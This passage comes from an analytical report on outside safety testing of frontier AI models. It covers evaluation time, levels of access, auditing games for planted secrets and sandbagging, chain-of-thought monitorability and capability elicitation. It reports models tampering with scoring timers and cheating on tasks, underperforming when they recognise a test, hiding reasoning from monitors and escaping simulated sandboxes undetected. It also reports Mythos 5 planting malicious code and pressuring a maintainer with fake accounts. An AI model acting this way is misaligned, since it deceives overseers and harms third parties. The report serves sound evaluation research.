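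METR also left some work undone after two weeks. It checked only 81 transcripts with a visible chain of thought for signs of sandbagging or other misbehaviour, and some of those came from the early checkpoint. A GPT-5 monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms. METR conceded that its evidence against sandbagging was weak, and hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

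### The dispute over testing time in 2025

METR's testing of o3 and o4-mini drew the most public attention to how long evaluators get. OpenAI said the testing lasted 15 days and METR said three weeks, which would agree if OpenAI was counting working days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quoted METR's description of this as a relatively short time. METR had tried only simple scaffolds and expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores.

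METR had six days with o1-preview and more than twice as long with o3, although the coverage made its time with o3 sound like a cut. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* carried a later correction stating that METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for o1. After the six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

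METR also had reservations, summarised in OpenAI's system card, that more days alone would not have removed. METR saw no signs of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily have been visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. METR had tested earlier checkpoints, with a subset of OpenAI's own test results to help interpret its findings. It also thought that testing a fully trained model could provide only limited assurance, and that stronger assurance might require testing during development.

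o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all runs, but these were concentrated in certain tasks. In one task, which asked the model to make code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. An evaluator who had time only to collect scores, and not to read the runs, would have recorded those 5 as outstanding work.

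Five days before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was cutting its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied, The Decoder reports, that automated procedures had made its testing more efficient. It also said that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.

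METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, which fits the newspaper's account well, but 15 days with o3, which does not. The six months for GPT-4 may not be directly comparable either. miclchen quotes OpenAI as starting to recruit outside experts about seven months before that model's release, but found no statement of how long any of them had access. Four months after the story, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better evaluation methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models.

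OpenAI's point about automation is a good one for tests that already exist, but it applies less to tests that need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, the safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

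### Whether more days would help

In the effort model above, access sets the ceiling on detection (a), and a short window limits effort (k). Suppose, purely for illustration, that each week allows one unit of effort:

| Access ceiling (a) | Detection after one week | Detection after four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 19% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 88% |

Three extra weeks raise the detection rate by about 10 percentage points with poor access and about 31 with good access. An evaluator who must choose between more time and better access should choose better access, which triples detection within the original week. But the two work best together, because evaluators need time to use deeper access.

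The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is the clearest case of a test that failed for reasons other than time. The model's cheating made the time horizon unreliable. METR tried discarding the runs with cheating, but that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Repeating the same tasks for another month would probably not have fixed this. Rewriting them might have helped, since METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, and rewriting takes time. METR also wanted to know whether future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release evaluation of any length, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

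Prebuilt automated tests can be very quick. METR replaced its results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a week of a bug warning, mostly by rerunning an existing test suite. More computing power can also shorten some searches. According to GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for ways around the model's safeguards. That would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in three days if the work divided neatly among them. Few external evaluators have that many chips, so the same search would take them far longer.

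Some work can also wait until after release. OpenAI planned to continue its automated search for as long as GPT-5.6 was in use. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 five weeks after that model came out. This leaves evaluators less to finish before release, but later testing is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. Ticong points out that an evaluator who arrives late misses the period when the developer can still change its safeguards before launch. The public version is also harder to test. Charnock and colleagues warn that its guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may prevent statistically significant results.

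Investigating an unexpected result can take longer than any testing window in the table. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI (2026) first published an incident report, then published its investigation of why the model had behaved this way on 23 October, about three months after the incident. A one-week test could have uncovered the behaviour but would have been too short for that investigation.

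The shortage of time is hardest to avoid when evaluators need new kinds of test. Old tests stop being useful when models reach the top score or the answers leak into training data. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models' training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Nobody could have built that version a year in advance. Astra scored 39% on it and Sol 5.5%, about a sevenfold difference between two models that had looked fairly close on the older test.

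METR has a similar problem with long tasks. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had very few tasks that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and it was still building more. Most of its difficulty ratings come from paying people to do the tasks, so rating a single 20-hour task takes at least 20 hours of a specialist's work. An evaluator can do most of this before it sees the model, if it knows early enough what kind of model is coming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as miclchen quotes it, described the outside testing as arranged at "fairly short notice". Apollo Research later declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the experiments it wanted would have taken a long time to develop.

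## What stays hidden when evaluators can only query the model?

METR spent most of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sending the model tasks and reading its responses, which is how outside testers have usually worked. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the audits that leading developers had volunteered for by January 2024. As far as the public knew, these audits relied on black-box access and limited documentation, such as the summary sheet released with a model.

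Casper and colleagues thought query access was too little, mainly because a model accepts so many possible inputs. A tester can try only a minute fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. Guessing works well enough for common failures but badly for backdoors, or for the strings of apparent gibberish that switch off some models' refusals, because nobody would think to type the necessary input.

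Evaluators who can only query a chatbot also have trouble telling why it didn't answer a question. If it declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the model may have refused, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the model may not know how. The evaluator sees much the same reply in each case. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

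Google had taken a different view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It maintained that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box auditing, as the minimum that an informative audit needs. Queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. (The last advantage holds only if the model treats a test like any other conversation, which is no longer a safe assumption.)

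### What each further kind of access adds

A language model chooses each word from a list of candidates, each with a probability, and a black-box tester sees only the chosen word. Suppose that on a certain prompt the model begins a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester would have to send that prompt about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer begin. With output probabilities, one query could reveal the risk, if the interface lists candidates that unlikely. The probabilities also show whether a change to the prompt made the dangerous answer more likely, even when the model still doesn't give it, so the tester can use them to decide which changes to try next.

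Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests or to forget dangerous facts, but the abilities can resurface after further training on a small number of examples. A tester who can fine-tune the model can therefore check whether an ability is still there. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues allow a simple form of it at the middle level of their scale. This difference matters because, in the experiments below, fine-tuning has a much better record than reading activations.

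A tester with access to a model's activations can investigate what information the model is using. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a model panders to the user's politics. A black-box tester can only try conversations and see whether the answers shift, while a white-box tester can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to guess whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no probe could distinguish the two, the model would be unlikely to pander on that basis in any conversation. This is stronger evidence than many unsycophantic replies, though a probe can also fail because it is a poor probe. Gradients make the search for failures faster because they show which change to an input would make a given failure more likely.

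Training data mostly helps testers interpret what they find. If the answers to a test were in the data, a high score means little. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Outside testers can use a developer's own test results to see which work they needn't repeat.

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not compare how much auditors found with different levels of access. Several groups have since run experiments closer to that comparison, and not all of the results favour deeper access.

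### Testing whether a model has really forgotten

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether testers who alter a model can find abilities that prompting misses. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They studied 65 models, made up of eight checkpoints from each method and one model that another group had released.

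Che and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge using 11 techniques. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it or disturbing its activations. The measure was accuracy on a set of multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gets about 25%. These are some of the results for the best checkpoint from each method:

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best prompt technique | After the best tampering technique |
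| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall score of the eight methods, and a tester who could only prompt the model would have concluded that it worked. But tampering showed that nearly all the knowledge was still there. Only tamper attack resistance withstood tampering fairly well, but the resulting model often had trouble with basic fluency.

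On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning techniques did at least as well as the best of the five prompt techniques. UK AISI then contributed a private prompt technique, which most of the team had no access to, as a stand-in for an unforeseen attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A tester could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract, though the estimate will sometimes be too low.

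The original model is a useful check because nothing in it had been hidden. On that model, the best prompting technique did slightly better than the best tampering. Tampering results also added little to forecasts of the worst case. When Che and colleagues used four other results to predict each model's worst result under prompting, including tampering results among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

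In models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, prompting recovered far less suppressed biology knowledge than fine-tuning did. This counts against the earlier objection to the effort model, that a clever evaluator might find by prompting most of what fine-tuning would reveal. Larger models might behave differently. A second experiment, on nine models mostly trained to refuse harmful requests, had a similar result, but nine models were too few to show whether success at tampering predicts success at prompting.

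### Teams looking for a planted secret

Testers in unlearning experiments know what to look for, but in an auditing game, one group trains a secret into a model and another has to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Teams with different access investigated a model whose hidden objective was a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

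That result is encouraging for auditors in general, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of access, because the one failure among four teams could also be due to differences in skill or luck. The game also included no innocent models, so it did not test whether teams would make false accusations.

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, included benign models in the audit. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning here that they did worse than they could on at least one test. The other three were benign, though two of them had harmless quirks that could look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

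In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, or about 32 per model. It could question the models, read transcripts and run probes on activations, but not train them. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
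| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the blue team had judged one of the five models correctly and had told the referee that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Training access then revealed that Cedar had been underperforming. When the team fine-tuned it on a single correct answer, its scores jumped, including on other questions. The same method helped to clear Maple. But the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking test, where Oak was underperforming, or train Yew at all. Its confidence that Oak was underperforming fell to 49%, and it finished with two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues later found that the missing training runs would probably have caught Oak and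 cleared Yew.

The blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers in both phases, so on this tiny sample its sensitivity was 50% with or without training access. With training access, it wrongly flagged two of the three non-sandbagging models, down from all three. The earlier calculations assumed a 5% false alarm rate, which now looks optimistic. If a tester flags every model, a developer has little reason to act on any particular flag.

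The evidence on reading activations was mixed. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, and Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying on them. But the probes also reacted to the harmless quirks, and the blue team couldn't tell how much to trust them, so it mostly relied on transcripts and prompting. Those black-box methods had mostly worked in an easier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, although they missed one sandbagger there too.

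Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the same kind of task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of benign models as well, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. That may not matter to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging in the short term. Training on other kinds of tasks, or training the model not to refuse, didn't work.

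### Where querying did better

Human auditors are scarce, and they can play each game only once because afterwards they know the secret. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues could run more than 11,000 investigations.

The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, in two ways, and then trained the copies not to confess, again in two ways. This produced 56 models. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every set-up and had one extra tool in most of them. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

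| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
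| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was a second model that wrote many varied inputs for the tool. Without the helper, the tools were useless, largely because the agent hardly used them. The agent never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

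The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, in only 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that a person can label and which surfaced features about AI governance. It found the bias in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

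No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model repeatedly generated users who worked at Anthropic, which was a fairly good clue to the behaviour.

The white-box tools performed poorly partly because the agent made poor use of their output. On a model that cheated at impossible coding problems, the autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, and the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. The agent was a small model from 2025, so repeating the experiment with a late-2026 model could give different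 results.

Even taken at face value, these results don't show that ordinary chat access is enough, because the most successful tools need control over how the conversation is formatted, which a developer can withhold. A tester with only ordinary chat would have stayed at 35.5%. AuditBench also didn't include fine-tuning, the method that did best in the other two experiments. Those experiments tested for hidden abilities, while AuditBench tested for hidden habits, so the results are compatible. The case for fine-tuning access when measuring dangerous capabilities looks strong. Evidence that reading activations helps is much more mixed, and the benefit depends on having people or agents who can use a noisy clue to work out what to ask the model.

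The success rate on the hardest quarter of the models averaged only 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If future models' concealment resembles that group's, neither kind of tool tested so far would help much.

### Low scores from models that recognise a test

Outside these games, nobody instructs a frontier model to hide anything, but a model might do so anyway. Taylor and colleagues list evidence that recent models already have most of the necessary abilities. The models can recognise some evaluations and behave differently in them, and they can adjust their performance to look like a weaker system. In contrived scenarios, some have schemed to reach a goal.

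A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is in a test. It may still do its best, but it may also sandbag, so a low score could reflect either a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone. Suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the earlier test, which has 90% sensitivity, and underperform without anyone noticing. The sensitivity drops to 45%, and the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 6.0%. The one-half is invented, and the difficulty is that nobody knows the real figure. A high score is still informative, because a model cannot fake an ability.

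Query-only access limits tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A high score shows that a model has the ability being tested, but good behaviour during a test doesn't show that a model won't sabotage its user's work, because a model that would do so would also behave well if it recognised the test.

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), records more signs than before that the model knew it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the software used to evaluate them. A badly misaligned model might therefore have had a chance to interfere with its own test.

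### What the written reasoning adds

According to IAPS, much of what is known about sandbagging comes from reading models' chains of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. It is also easy for outside testers to do, since the developer only has to leave the reasoning visible.

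Reading a model's reasoning has never been a complete solution. The seven sandbagging alarms in METR's transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were all false. In the sandbagging game, the red team had trained the underperformance directly into the models, so reading the models' reasoning would not have helped.

A model's written reasoning is useful to an evaluator only if the model needs to write its thoughts down and doesn't control which ones it writes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured both at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that initial training that makes a model better at predicting text, which developers already aim for, also makes it better at reasoning without writing anything. Some architecture changes do too. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text written by other models can both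 improve a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers build more intelligent systems.

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had published a more comforting result on how well models can control their written reasoning. Models did surprisingly badly when researchers told them how to write it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined quickly with more post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and with more time to think. The November study found that reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, can instead increase control. The effect of further training therefore seems to depend on the training used.

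UK AISI has measured the same properties in models before their release. On 2 December it announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of these properties were weakening. Some weakened faster than it had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was an estimated 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their reasoning whatever UK AISI explicitly told them to leave out, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures on how often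 models leave things out in ordinary use.

UK AISI also tested a monitor in the position of an evaluator who sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded without raising an alarm. Earlier models had scored less than 15%, and an unnamed newer model scored 32%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

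OpenAI found something similar in GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong essay, quotes the model's system card, which acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The essay predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI currently relies on it for. It also complains that OpenAI has no promising substitute and doesn't use other white-box techniques, although the company is investing more in alternatives.

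A fixed level of access is therefore becoming less useful to outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues' lowest level includes the chain of thought. That level probably reveals less about GPT-6 Astra than it did about a 2025 model, even if the contract is identical. Deeper access could make up some of the loss, but activation tools have had mixed results so far, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

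### Planted behaviours and natural ones

All the experiments with planted secrets or suppressed knowledge used models much weaker than today's frontier models. Che and colleagues used a single 8-billion-parameter model. Both sandbagging models in the auditing game were based on Llama 3.3 70B, as were the models behind AuditBench's main results. It is hard to say which way this biases the findings.

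The planted behaviours are probably too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's internals. A tendency that emerged gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely and be harder to read. This would affect white-box tools in particular, so even their modest results on AuditBench may overstate how well they would detect such a tendency. Taylor and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning may restore performance more easily in their models than in a model that was not deliberately trained to underperform.

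Other features probably make them too hard. The red team set out to defeat the blue team, which is a fair imitation of a malicious developer but a harsh one of an accident in training. A natural sandbagger might have to reason about when to underperform, and so give itself away in its chain of thought. (Taylor and colleagues note that it might also adapt to resist the tester's methods, in which case it would be harder to catch.)

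AuditBench's scoring is also more lenient than a real evaluation would be. Every model in it has something to find, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. An evaluator of a frontier model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and would seriously harm its reputation by publishing ten accusations in the hope that one was true. The sandbagging game did penalise false accusations, and the blue team did badly, but this was one team with ten models, including those in the trial game. Taylor and colleagues say this is too few to estimate detection rates.

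Some natural failures are visible from outside in a model's actions. In July 2026, for example, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, though nobody had trained it to do so for an experiment. But evaluators can't tell from such cases how many natural failures stay hidden.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, is the closest thing to an auditing game on real models. It tested whether four frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed instance. There may well have been none, but because nobody had planted a hidden behavior in these models, the result can't be checked against a known answer.

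## How much effort at drawing out a model's abilities is enough?

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That score came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

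The same model got both scores on the same test, so the 30-point difference is an example of an elicitation gap, the gap between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, and a model that masters it may be no help to a bioterrorist. But an evaluator of dangerous capabilities could also get the equivalent of the lower score without making any obvious mistake.

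ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups, using results from the previous model. On the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
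| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard set-up, raising the reasoning effort from low to max more than tripled the score, to 62.7%. An evaluator with only that set-up could have concluded that this was about the model's limit. With the adapted set-up, the model scored 96.7% with the reasoning effort at "none", and at lower cost.

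In July, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and found two settings that raised them. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's own set-up retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. This raised Sol's score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, thought developers could use different settings if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

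OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate an embarrassing score on a reasoning test. Developers hope for low scores on tests of bioweapons knowledge, so they have much less reason to investigate when they get one.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k:

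| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A model's pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. Pass rates like this are the main statistics UK AISI reports from its pre-release tests, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

A 5% success rate across a set of tasks can be misleading, though. A model that always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but it would still solve only those 5 if given ten attempts at each task. An evaluator who tries each task once can't distinguish this model from one with a 5% chance on every task.

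Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if they can recognise a success. A hacker knows when they have broken into a network, but a novice with ten protocols for growing a virus, of which one is right, may not know which to use.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how repeated attempts and feedback affect models' scores. At UK AISI, they ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs they told it whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An evaluator who allows one answer and gives no feedback will therefore underestimate what the model could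 do for an attacker whose target provides feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten shorter runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens across runs, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. The way of dividing tokens that an evaluator found best for last year's model may therefore not be best for current ones.

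### Cyberattacks with larger token budgets

Until late 2025, stopping a test of hacking ability early made little difference to the results, because most models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. The models could solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt but not with 10 million.

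The same pattern holds for longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks, one corporate and one industrial. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

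The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack. A few months later, UK AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. An earlier checkpoint was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens.

Token budgets also affect time horizons. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. UK AISI bases these horizons on an 80% success rate, while METR uses 50%.

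The tokens a model needs increase roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The corporate attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that UK AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A small budget can also make models' progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

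More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual published budget for each benchmark with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
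| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual software budgets were already large, which explains some of the difference. But HealthBench's usual budget was tiny, and making it 600 times larger barely changed the results. UK AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a test of biological knowledge might need far fewer tokens than a hacking test, but none of these benchmarks measures help with biological weapons.

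### Repairing the scaffold

The scaffold was METR's main problem when it tested o1-preview in 2024. METR found that neither o1-preview nor the smaller o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had evaluated. But it did not treat the scores as an upper limit on the models' abilities, because many of the failures looked fixable. If a model fails because it keeps calling a tool in the wrong format, the failure reveals little about its ability to do the task. Someone has to read the record of the run, find the problem and fix it, without knowing how many similar problems remain.

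By November 2025, METR had more reason to believe that a model had done about as well as it could, because it had checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures and token limits. With GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the main difficulty was cheating. The following month, METR (2026) published a note on how to measure ability. Its author thought a plain score was fine if extra spending barely changed it, but that evaluators needed a measure that accounted for spending where extra spending raised the score a lot.

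### Using training to find hidden abilities

Evaluators can rarely tell how fully they have drawn out a model's abilities, because they don't know what the model could have done. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by training models to hide known abilities. The models learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

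Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good answers to train on. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

Training on answers from a weaker model, instead of on good examples, often left performance far below the model's true level. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. Rewarding the model for correct answers often worked, but only if it already got one right sometimes.

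In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on a coding task.

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why naturally hidden abilities might be harder to find than the ones they locked. In their small-scale test, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. They also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples. This is a bigger problem in late 2026 than it was in 2024. It also means that fine-tuning requires experts' time to write or check the examples.

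### What it costs, and who pays

Kraakman's detection condition requires that a gatekeeper can detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Some of the costs of evaluating models are public:

| Item | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
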